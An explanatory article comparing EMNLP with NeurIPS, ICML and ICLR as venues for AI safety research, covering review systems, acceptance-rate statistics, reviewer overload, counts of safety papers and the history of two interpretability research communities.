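# EMNLP compared with NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as a venue for AI safety research

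## The four conferences and how each reviews papers

EMNLP, short for Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, is a yearly academic conference on software that works with human language. It is organised by SIGDAT, a special interest group of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), according to Stony Brook University's *EMNLP 2026*. The conference has grown from 14 accepted papers at its first edition to more than 3,000 at its thirtieth, held in Suzhou in November 2025. Papers at such conferences are full, peer-reviewed publications, and computer scientists give them the weight that other fields give journal articles. The ACL also runs a conference under its own name, and its regional chapters run NAACL in the Americas and EACL in Europe. EMNLP and these three conferences are the main ACL-family venues, and they share one reviewing system.

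NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) are the leading general machine learning conferences, so their papers may be about images, robots or pure theory as easily as language. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026, up from 6,538 in 2023. ICLR received 19,525 in 2026. NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on December 6, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS October newsletter, 2026).

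All four publish research on AI safety, a loose label for work to keep AI systems from causing harm, through their own faults or through misuse. Alignment is the part that tries to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its outputs, often by examining its internal parts. Much interpretability research has a safety motive, but not all of it does. For example, ACL's special theme in 2026 was the closely related subject of explainability, and the chairs' preface to *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026) lists trust, fairness and the diagnosis of errors as reasons to care about it.

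### From ARR to EMNLP

Suppose a team has found the internal signals that a language model uses when it refuses a dangerous request, and wants to present the result at EMNLP 2026. The team first submits the paper to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a common pool of reviewers that works in cycles through the year. According to the dates in EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers*, the last usable deadline was May 25, 2026. The paper must be anonymous, have no more than eight pages (four for a short paper) and include a section on limitations. The team also picks an area, which helps ARR find suitable reviewers. "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP" would fit this paper. The list also includes "LLM Security" (LLM stands for large language model), but no area has safety or alignment in its name.

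ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024) define a complete ARR review as three reviews and a meta-review, in which the area chair, a more senior researcher, weighs the three reviews. For EMNLP 2026, authors could respond to reviewers from July 7 to July 13, and the meta-reviews came out on July 30.

At that point no venue has accepted or rejected the paper. The team can commit it to EMNLP, for which the 2026 deadline was August 2. It can also revise the paper and resubmit it to a later ACL Rolling Review (ARR) cycle with a point-by-point reply to the reviewers, who will be the same people if possible. Very low meta-review scores restrict resubmission. The team can also submit the paper elsewhere, because under ARR's call for papers a paper is no longer under review once it has its meta-review. Authors name a preferred venue when they first submit, but this is used only to calculate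 acceptance rates, and they can later use reviews from one cycle to commit the paper to another ACL-family venue.

Once the team commits the paper, senior area chairs read it along with the reviews and meta-review, and make a recommendation. EMNLP's program chairs then make the final decision, which in 2026 they announced on August 20. They can accept the paper to the main conference, accept it to Findings, or reject it. Findings is a second tier for papers that miss the main conference but are still what the EMNLP 2025 chairs called "solid work with sufficient substance, quality and novelty". The process is slow, and Reiter (2026), in *What is the purpose of ACL conferences*, estimates about three months for reviewing and another three before the conference.

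ARR shows reviews to the paper's authors and the people handling it, but does not publish them before or after the decision. Authors may choose to make the anonymous submission itself public.

### Direct submission to the machine-learning conferences

At NeurIPS the same paper would go straight to the conference, which finds the reviewers and makes the decision. Under the NeurIPS handbook (2026), papers can have up to nine pages, and the discussion after the reviews has three phases. First, the authors reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters. Reviewers and area chairs then read the replies and can ask the authors further questions. In the last phase, reviewers and area chairs continue the discussion where the authors can't see it. Replies may include new results, but authors can't upload a revised paper, so the reviewers still judge the original. This year NeurIPS also tried an early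 meta-review, which area chairs write before the authors respond. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) presents it as guidance for the authors' reply.

When a paper rejected by NeurIPS is resubmitted, it gets new reviewers and its earlier reviews don't carry over. Under the NeurIPS handbook, reviewers should not search for the earlier reviews of a resubmission. ARR, by contrast, is designed to carry reviews over from one submission to the next.

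NeurIPS keeps reviews private until decisions are out, then publishes the reviews, meta-reviews and discussion of every accepted paper without the reviewers' names. If a paper is rejected, its authors have two weeks to choose the same treatment, which also makes their own names public. ICML also takes papers directly and lets authors respond to reviews. Anyone can read the reviews of its accepted 2025 papers on OpenReview, the website that hosts the process. ICLR is the most open of the three, with submissions and reviews appearing on OpenReview while the discussion is still running. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) describes ICLR's process as fully public. The reviews of papers ICLR rejects also stay on the site.

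### What an acceptance rate counts

In the preface to ACL's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025), the program chairs reported 1,811 main-conference papers out of 8,174 submissions, or 22.2%. Authors committed only 4,512 of those submissions to EMNLP, and the main conference accepted 40.1% of them. The other 3,662 entered ARR but never reached EMNLP's senior area chairs. Authors withdrew 778 of these before they had three reviews, and the organisers desk-rejected another 670 without a full assessment. Most of the remaining 2,200 or so presumably belonged to people who saw their scores and decided to revise or submit elsewhere.

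ICLR's 27.4% acceptance rate similarly counts papers that never reached a decision. The conference accepted 5,355 of 19,525 submissions, but authors withdrew 5,042, and only 13,763 received decisions.

| Conference | Submissions | Committed or decided | Accepted | Share of submissions | Share of committed or decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2025, main conference | 8,174 | 4,512 | 1,811 | 22.2% | 40.1% |
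| ACL 2026, main conference | 12,148 | 6,564 | 2,296 | 18.9% | 35.0% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 13,763 | 5,355 | 27.4% | 38.9% |

*NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*, a forum post by the user root (2025), reports that NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions, or 24.5%. EMNLP's 40.1% is a share of committed papers, not of all submissions, so comparing it with the NeurIPS rate would wrongly suggest that EMNLP is far easier to get into. EMNLP's main conference accepted a slightly smaller share of submissions than NeurIPS did. With the 1,417 Findings papers included, EMNLP 2025 published 39.5% of submissions and 71.5% of committed papers. Even acceptance rates calculated the same way provide little evidence of how hard each conference is to get into, because the conferences draw on different pools of authors.

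### Preprints

A preprint is a version of a paper that its authors post online before or during review. ACL-family venues used to restrict preprints to stop reviewers from learning whose work they were judging. Authors could not post a version with their names on it during an "anonymity period", which began a month before the submission deadline and lasted until the decision. Preprints posted before the period could stay up. On the EMNLP 2026 calendar, the ban would have run from late April to August 20, a long wait for researchers in fast-moving subjects, including some who work on interpretability.

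The ACL dropped the restriction on February 15, 2024, so authors may now post and discuss a named preprint at any time. ARR still makes a team eligible for special awards and gives it priority in borderline decisions if it promises not to post one until the meta-reviews are out. A team that breaks this promise risks desk rejection. The rules are now similar to those of NeurIPS, which permits named preprints and tells reviewers not to search for them, but warns that aggressively advertising a paper under review may count as a violation.

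### Too many papers

More than half of the papers submitted for EMNLP 2025 lacked at least one review when the deadline passed. The chairs filled the gaps with reminders and emergency reviewers. A new penalty also barred "highly irresponsible" reviewers from committing their own papers to EMNLP or submitting to the next cycle. It applied to reviewers who had been assigned at least three papers from the start, delivered no reviews despite repeated reminders, and gave no notice of a delay or emergency. The chairs penalized only 69 of 13,048 reviewers, about 0.5%.

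The shortage was much worse a year later. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* reports 17,087 submissions and 10,636 qualified reviewers for the cycle that fed EMNLP 2026. At three reviews per paper, that is nearly five reviews per reviewer, compared with fewer than two in 2025, though ARR may have counted reviewers slightly differently in the two years. The editors lowered the qualifications for reviewers and gave more work to authors with several submissions. They also apologised for telling people so late.

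Since October, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has reviewed only as many papers as its reviewers can handle, under its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026). A submission is guaranteed review if a qualified person vouches for it and agrees to serve as a reviewer or chair. The others enter a lottery for the remaining capacity, and ARR desk-rejects those not selected. No one may be an author on more than 20 submissions in a cycle, or first author on more than five. The policy first applied to papers due on October 12, the deadline in NAACL's *Call for Main Conference Papers* (2026). A safety team with no qualified reviewer among its members must either find an outside researcher willing to vouch for its paper and serve as a reviewer or chair, or enter the lottery.

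NeurIPS 2026 penalizes late reviewers by withholding the reviews of their own papers. Late reviewers and all their co-authors cannot see those reviews until the late reviewers finish, or until two days before the author response period ends. For gross negligence, the chairs may desk-reject the reviewer's submissions, and area chairs face the same treatment. ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers for its 24,661 papers, somewhat more reviewers per paper than ARR had in May.

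### Machine-written reviews and invented references

Such heavy loads can tempt reviewers to have a language model write their reviews. ICLR 2026 ran two detectors for machine-written text on more than 75,000 reviews. When both marked a review as entirely machine-written, the organisers told the area chair, who could consider that when judging the review's quality. They did not penalise reviewers based on the detectors alone, because detectors make mistakes and a reviewer may use a model to polish sound judgements. ICLR removes reviewers who repeatedly write low-quality reviews from its pool. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has stricter written rules, which list machine-written reviews among the offences for which it can label someone "highly irresponsible".

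ICML 2026 ran a randomised trial of its rules on reviewers' use of language models. Voss reports that average scores under the different rules differed by 0.002 points. Reviewers may have ignored the rules, the permitted help may have changed little, or many individual scores may have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. The trial does not show that a model could replace a reviewer. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) found only limited agreement between machine-written and human reviews of papers from ARR's 2025 cycles.

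Both NeurIPS and EMNLP ran experiments on the use of AI in reviewing in 2026. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigned participating reviewers to work without a language model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. EMNLP offered machine-written reviews to authors who wanted them, but did not use these reviews in its decisions. UT Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes the EMNLP study, which compares the reviews' usefulness and factual accuracy.

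Authors use the same tools, and references to papers that do not exist are an easily checked sign of this. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025, including workshops. They took the references that mentioned an ACL venue or the preprint server arXiv and matched their titles against databases, then checked by hand the 2,950 papers with at least one suspect reference. They confirmed an invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025 accounted for 154, or 3.7% of its papers, and 105 of those were in the main conference or Findings.

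The true figures are probably higher, because the search covered only some references and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. An invented reference does not necessarily mean that a machine wrote the paper, because authors also copy faulty entries from search engines and reference managers. But three reviewers, an area chair and a senior area chair let each of those 105 papers through. The study has no figures for the machine-learning conferences, so it cannot show that ACL-family reviewing is laxer than theirs.

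ICLR 2026 checked references during review, with at least three people looking at each suspect paper, and desk-rejected the confirmed cases. ACL 2026 checked references systematically only in the final versions, then rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted. EMNLP 2026 set a harsher penalty in advance, under which an offending paper's authors might all lose the right to commit work to that year's conference and the next.

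### Do open reviews give better decisions?

Nobody seems to know whether public reviewing leads to better decisions than private reviewing. The ICML and NeurIPS trials varied how reviewers could use language models but did not vary who could read the reviews. Comparing ICLR's decisions with EMNLP's would not settle the question, since the two conferences also differ in subject, reviewers and the chance to revise between rounds. A proper test would have one conference randomly assign papers to public or private reviewing, then ask a second panel which decisions were sound.

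Public reviews let outsiders see why a paper was accepted and notice when a reviewer read it carelessly. They may also make reviewers more guarded, and at ICLR the criticisms of a rejected paper stay public. As a compromise, NeurIPS publishes the reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, so good papers that it wrongly rejected are the hardest for an auditor to find. ACL Rolling Review lets authors and reviewers donate their data for research, which it may release after acceptance for accepted papers and after two years for the rest.

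In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview let a user collect and publish the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of ICLR's submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR restored every score to what it was before the authors responded, froze the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair. ARR, where nearly all reviews were already final, had to replace chairs on only nine papers. The incident is a little evidence for hiding names securely, which ICLR and ARR both try to do, but it doesn't settle whether the reviews themselves should be public. ICLR's organisers later found that acceptances had followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, which is reassuring about consistency but doesn't show whether the reviewers were right.

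## How much safety research each conference publishes

### What counts as a safety paper

To estimate how much safety work the conferences publish, researchers have had language models sort accepted papers by title and abstract. The results depend heavily on how the researchers define safety for the models.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broad definition of safety research. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Some of the safety keywords, such as "power-seeking", are specific to worries about advanced AI, but others, such as "out-of-distribution" and "validation", are common throughout machine learning. The search therefore matched many irrelevant papers, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read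 each match and keep it only if its main contribution was to safety or ethics. They told the model to treat safety as the technical problem of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved. This left 6,442 papers on safety and ethics combined. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, defined safety research more narrowly, as work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. They classed most work on robustness, uncertainty and the explanation of narrower systems separately, as reliability research. A method that helps an image classifier cope with blurry photographs could be safety research under the broad definition, but it is reliability research under theirs. Similar work on a large language model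 can count as safety research under both.

The two definitions give different results for most papers. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers in their collection to ones that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. On a first pass, their classifier labeled only 27.3% of these papers as safety. It put 31.0% in reliability, 32.1% in general machine learning and 9.6% in ethics.

People disagree about whether the papers that moved to reliability should count as safety research. Robustness has long been on technical safety agendas, and a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions can hurt people, but Silva and Oduro wanted to avoid counting every improvement in reliability as progress on safety. Explainability causes a similar gap. Of the 344 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller placed in a separate explainability category, the narrow classifier put 44.5% in reliability and only 19.2% in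 safety.

The papers that moved to general machine learning have a weaker case for counting as safety research. According to Silva and Oduro, these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where a system learning by trial and error avoids actions it has little data about. The broad count therefore probably includes many papers that few safety researchers would consider safety research. The two classifiers agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers, so the problem seems specific to the word "safety".

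### Growth at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS

A count from July 2026 covers every paper accepted by ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and by NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Its definition of safety is close to the narrow one and again puts reliability and explainability in a separate class. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as safety based on their titles and abstracts.

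| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

ICLR and ICML accepted more safety papers in 2026 than all three conferences did in 2025. The share of accepted papers that were about safety grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. The three conferences have similar shares, so there is little reason to consider any one of them the main venue for safety research. The people who made the count published the classifier's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can contest a label, but their summary gives no error rate.

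They also searched the papers for links to any of the safety organisations, training programmes and funders on a list. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text they could retrieve had one. The search missed organisations not on the list and some acknowledgements deep in appendices, so the true numbers are higher. Even so, most of the recent growth seems to come from researchers outside safety organisations.

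### A count that includes EMNLP

Silva and Oduro's count covers ten venues: ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, the general AI conference AAAI, and three conferences on ethics and society. These venues accepted 69,290 papers between 2020 and 2025, of which Silva and Oduro confirmed 2,182 as safety papers. Safety papers made up 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (34 papers), 1.5% in 2023 (160), 4.0% in 2024 (580) and 6.4% in 2025 (1,282). In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

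DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first sorted all the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning, with instructions to choose safety or ethics in unclear cases. This produced 3,172 safety candidates. A later version of the model then reread each candidate with a longer prompt and classified safety as a side note, one of several equal goals or the main goal. Silva and Oduro discarded the papers in which safety was a side note, almost a third of the candidates.

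To test the labels, they had a model from a different family, Gemma 4, repeat both stages on samples of papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper should pass the first stage, and 85% of the time on whether its subject was central enough to pass the second. Most papers passed the second stage, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46 for that decision. One author then labelled the cases where the models disagreed, and agreed with the original label in 29 of 34 disputes about centrality. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so any errors they shared would have been missed.

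The growth is more certain than the exact share in any year. The share of papers that passed the first stage rose along with the share that passed both, staying about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher, so the strictness of the second stage did not create the trend.

In 2025, safety papers made up an average of 6.4% of papers at the seven machine-learning and language conferences in the count. At that rate, EMNLP's main conference would have published about 115 safety papers and NeurIPS nearly 340, because NeurIPS is about three times as large. The average is only a rough guide to EMNLP, partly because the narrow definition counts most research on social bias in language models as ethics, even though many people would call a model that insults or stereotypes its users unsafe.

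Adding the two subjects together avoids that problem, but the available counts conflict on which conferences publish more. Silva and Oduro's totals imply about 1,590 safety and ethics papers at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, or 10.9% of accepted papers, compared with 6.2% at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI. Roytburg and Miller kept 4.1% of the ACL-family papers they collected, compared with 6.7% at NeurIPS, 5.7% at ICLR and 5.1% at ICML. Their ACL-family collection includes workshops, demonstrations and Findings papers, and their keyword search may have missed papers that Silva and Oduro's classifier caught. Neither comparison is good evidence that ACL-family venues neglect safety.

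### What the counts leave out

Silva and Oduro counted only main-track papers, so their EMNLP figure excludes Findings papers. Across ACL, EMNLP and NAACL in 2024 and 2025, Sakai and colleagues counted 5,540 Findings papers and 6,997 main-conference papers, so a main-track count omits 44% of the total. If safety papers were as common in Findings as in the average main track, EMNLP's total for 2025 would be about 200 instead of 115.

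The ten-venue count also omits datasets-and-benchmarks tracks, so it misses some tests of whether models behave safely. The July 2026 count probably omits them too, because its totals of accepted papers at the same three conferences for 2020, 2022 and 2023 exactly match Silva and Oduro's.

Although the two counts cover nearly the same papers, subtracting the safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from the ten-venue total would not give the correct number for the other conferences. Silva and Oduro removed papers in which safety was a side note, while the July 2026 count scored papers on how central safety was but apparently kept the low scorers in its total. Subtracting the broader count from the stricter one would leave too few papers for EMNLP and the rest. The two counts also used different prompts and different versions of the model.

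### Subjects and evidence

Interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its failures (422), and alignment training (398) make up 72% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Their "narrow" definition covers interpretability broadly, including any work that gives general insight into how models, even toy ones, represent information or reason. Without interpretability and a little work on monitoring, safety's share in 2025 would be about 4.3% instead of 6.4%.

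The topics of safety papers have changed as chatbots have spread. In 2020, 56% of safety papers were about understanding models, but by 2025 only 33% were. Over the same period, the share about attacking models, defending them, training them to behave and evaluating their risks rose from 18% to 60%. Theoretical work on the foundations of intelligent agents fell from 18% to under 1%.

Some of the subjects most common in public warnings about AI hardly appear. Dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and deception, biological risk, and control (keeping a model safe even if it is trying to evade its overseers) have only 28 papers between them. The July 2026 count found more on some of these, including 55 papers on dangerous capabilities, but only nine on control. Both counts omit workshops, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears, so many people may study a subject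 even if it has few conference papers.

Nearly 94% of the safety papers in the ten-venue count use automated metrics, 38% analyse the inside of a model and 21% design attacks. Only about 1% report studies with people, and fewer still use evidence from deployed systems. Silva and Oduro see this as a serious fault. They argue that AI safety has ignored harm to Black people, and they found no safety paper that named a Black community in its abstract. They acknowledge that their definition classes most work on bias as ethics, so they also checked the abstracts' vocabulary independently of the class labels and found that only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups. Abstracts leave out a lot, but these conferences clearly reward safety research that a team can do with a model and a benchmark.

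Two well-known papers from 2022 show the range of this work. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., EMNLP) used one language model to write questions meant to provoke another into harmful replies, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., NeurIPS) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on human-written example answers and human rankings of the model's outputs.

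Safety research doesn't divide cleanly between EMNLP for tests of a model's language and NeurIPS for training methods. The July 2026 count included 286 red-teaming papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and a team with a new way to red-team a chatbot could reasonably submit it to any of the four conferences.

### Safety research in other languages

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (EMNLP 2025, main proceedings), Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on the safety of large language models from ACL-family conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. They found that the research was overwhelmingly about English. Even widely used languages with plenty of available text got little attention, and researchers rarely studied a language other than English on its own. This is a practical problem because a safeguard that works in English may fail when a user switches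 to another language.

Yong and colleagues describe the gap between English-only safety publications and those covering other languages as growing, and in absolute numbers it is. English-only publications at these venues rose from 11 in 2022 to 118 in 2024, while those covering any other language rose from two to 35. But the second group grew faster, raising its share of the total from 15% to 23%.

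The same figures are evidence of growth on the ACL side. Together, the two groups rose from 13 publications in 2022 to 153 in 2024, about a twelvefold increase. In the July 2026 count, safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose about eightfold over the same two years. The definitions differ and 13 is a small base, so the comparison can't show that ACL-family venues grew faster, but it does suggest that their safety research also grew rapidly.

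### Submissions to EMNLP

Counts of accepted papers leave out rejected work. OpenAccept's *Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP)* lists 4,190 submissions in 2022, 4,909 in 2023, 6,105 in 2024 and 8,174 in 2025, so the total nearly doubled in three years. The reviewing cycle that supplied papers to EMNLP 2026 received about twice as many as EMNLP 2025 did, but some may have been intended for other conferences.

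Submission areas are a poor guide to how many of these papers were about safety. EMNLP's 2024 call for papers had no safety area. At the time, ACL Rolling Review's *Area Keywords at ARR* put red teaming under "Language Modeling", adversarial attacks under "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP", and bias and toxicity in chatbots under "Dialogue and Interactive Systems". Closely related safety papers could therefore have gone to different groups of reviewers.

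EMNLP apparently added "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" as an area in 2025, listing it first in its call for papers. ACL's *Main Conference* includes the same area for 2026. EMNLP's 2026 list, reproduced in LINGUIST List's *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2026), has "LLM Security" instead. That name suits a paper on breaking a chatbot's safeguards better than one on teaching a model human values. Authors choose from a different list when they submit to ACL Rolling Review, and in late November 2026 that list had neither a safety area nor a security area.

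Even where a suitable area exists, the number of papers in it isn't public. ACL Rolling Review's statistics page for the May 2026 cycle has headings for total submissions, withdrawals, desk rejections and scores, but not for areas. ARR clearly could count papers by topic, since its keyword page lists tracking submissions by subtopic as a possible future use of the keywords. Counts by keyword would also be more informative than counts by area, because the areas keep changing.

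For now, growth in alignment submissions to EMNLP can only be inferred from accepted papers and total submissions. If safety's share of EMNLP submissions matched its share of accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, EMNLP received about 40 safety papers in 2022 and about 500 in 2025. This estimate assumes that EMNLP attracts safety researchers as strongly as the other three do and that reviewers accept safety papers at the same rate as other papers, and both assumptions are uncertain. But total submissions almost doubled while safety's share rose at every group of conferences with yearly figures, so a large increase is very likely even if the estimate of 500 is far from the true number.

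## Why interpretability researchers use different venues

Interpretability is the most common subject among the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted, but two communities work on it. One developed around ACL-family venues. The other developed around AI safety, calls its work "mechanistic interpretability", and prefers machine-learning conferences. Their methods overlap so much that whether a paper is labelled "mechanistic" can depend more on who wrote it than on what they did.

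### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish two technical and two cultural meanings of the term.

| Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model linking its input to its output |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community |
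| Broad cultural | All interpretability research in AI, especially on language models |

Activation patching shows how these meanings differ. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies an activation (numbers the model computes on the way to its answer) from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. For example, a model might correctly complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If replacing one component's activation with the one from a sentence about other people changes the answer, that component helps the model choose the name.

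Patching meets both technical definitions, because it intervenes on a model's internals and observes the effect. Probing, an older technique, meets only the broad definition. A researcher trains a small classifier to predict something, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it.

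In the narrow cultural sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, whether a paper counts as mechanistic depends on how its lead authors entered the field. This would exclude even the two 2020 papers that, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, first applied patching to neural networks. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig et al., 2020) used patching to study gender bias in language models, and a version appeared at NeurIPS. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger et al., 2020) used it on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and was presented at BlackboxNLP, an ACL-family workshop.

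Yet Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, credited patching to a 2022 paper on ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model. Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, classified patching as mechanistic but ROME, which relies on patching, as non-mechanistic. A newcomer who learned patching from the guide would have had little reason to look for the 2020 papers.

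Some researchers want a stricter technical definition of mechanistic interpretability that requires an explanation to trace the whole causal path from input to output. This would exclude most early mechanistic work, including a celebrated result on "induction heads". These components help a model continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after ABABA, by finding what followed the previous A. The result explains that step, but not how the model recognises the repetition or turns what it finds into a prediction.

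### Two histories

By 2016, language researchers were publishing analyses of neural networks, many about whether the networks had learned linguistic structure. These researchers often struggled to find an audience until BlackboxNLP began at EMNLP in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. ACL added an area for interpretability and analysis in 2020. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) found that ACL and EMNLP published 90 papers in this area in 2020 and 160 in 2023. No other area that existed throughout the period grew as fast.

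The mechanistic interpretability community began with image models. Chris Olah coined the term in the Circuits articles, which researchers at OpenAI published online from March 2020 to April 2021. At the time, most interpretability research on image models used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a decision. Olah wanted a name for the more ambitious work of figuring out what a network's neurons and weights compute. This approach was new in computer vision, but researchers from the project moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, another community was already studying language models with similar goals and methods.

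Many of the people who followed them came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops, and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. They then began publishing more at machine-learning conferences, and in 2024 they held their own workshop at ICML.

### Reasons for the split

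Because of its interest in safety, the mechanistic interpretability community had its own sources of people and money. Many members joined because they thought language models could threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. MATS, a training programme, became a common way to enter the field. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave millions in research grants. Newcomers could therefore find colleagues, funding and readers without attending an ACL conference.

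Some people were also wary of publishing at all, arguing that interpretability findings might help developers build more dangerous systems. Others in the community wanted closer contact with academics.

The two communities were unfamiliar with each other. Popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often started the history of language model research in 2021 or 2022, leaving out earlier work. Many ACL-side researchers did not know that a second community was growing on the forums. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic researchers may have taken their absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

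The ACL's old restriction on preprints plausibly also discouraged researchers who were used to posting results as soon as they had them. It was probably not the main reason they used other venues, because the community published little at any academic venue before 2023, and mechanistic interpretability workshops were still held at NeurIPS and ICML after the ACL dropped the restriction in February 2024.

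Some researchers in the ACL community tried to bring the groups together. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to ACL-family venues, and that year's BlackboxNLP included a panel with some of them. Nanda conceded there that the mechanistic community was engaging more with machine-learning conferences, but not with the venues that specialised in interpreting language models.

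### The rediscovery dispute

As more mechanistic interpretability papers appeared in 2023, language researchers complained that some of the ideas were old. Belinkov wrote that one paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations failed "to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years, including direct precedents and stronger baselines. Jacob Andreas, another language researcher, joked that it was the time of year for reinventing probing.

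Sparse autoencoders show how old and new work connect. These small networks re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature has a clear meaning. Promising results from Anthropic in 2023 inspired many mechanistic papers, but ACL-side researchers had been publishing on sparse encodings since at least 2018.

According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the mechanistic side replied that its detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. The paper cites nobody who made this argument, so it is hard to know how widely people held it or which results they had in mind. Induction heads would be a reasonable example. Attention heads are the components that move information between words. Earlier researchers had described what individual heads do, whereas the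 induction-head work explained how pairs of them interact. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that such findings excited ACL-side researchers too.

The complaint and the reply can both be right, because a team can use an old tool to make a new finding. Saphra and Wiegreffe tell the history largely from the perspective of the ACL community, where both had published earlier work, although they thank Olah and Nanda for discussion and feedback. Their examples still make a strong case that mechanistic researchers often overlooked relevant papers.

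Overlooking language researchers' work meant missing useful findings as well as failing to give credit. By 2019, language researchers had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, which showed the need to test methods on untrained networks. The organisers of BlackboxNLP were still making this point in 2026, citing a 2025 preprint which found that probes, sparse autoencoders and other popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks.

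### Who uses ACL-side interpretability research

A mechanistic researcher might still avoid ACL-family venues if nobody there used interpretability findings. Mosbach and colleagues tested the common criticism that interpretability and analysis research has little effect on the rest of language research. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting with every paper published at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023 and adding the papers they cited and the papers that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people and annotated 556 papers by theme.

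Interpretability papers were well cited. A randomly chosen one from ACL or EMNLP in 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper. Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects, though this was also true of other areas. Mosbach and colleagues used a classifier to guess the subject of papers from outside the two conferences. It correctly identified whether a paper was interpretability research 78.1% of the time on one test set and 87.8% on another, so the shares of citations from each subject are approximate.

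In the survey, 61% of respondents did not work on interpretability. Of these, 60% said interpretability research had given them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed how they thought about models' abilities and limits. Respondents generally thought that progress in language research over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did, perhaps because they know the field's weaknesses better or because outsiders read only its best papers.

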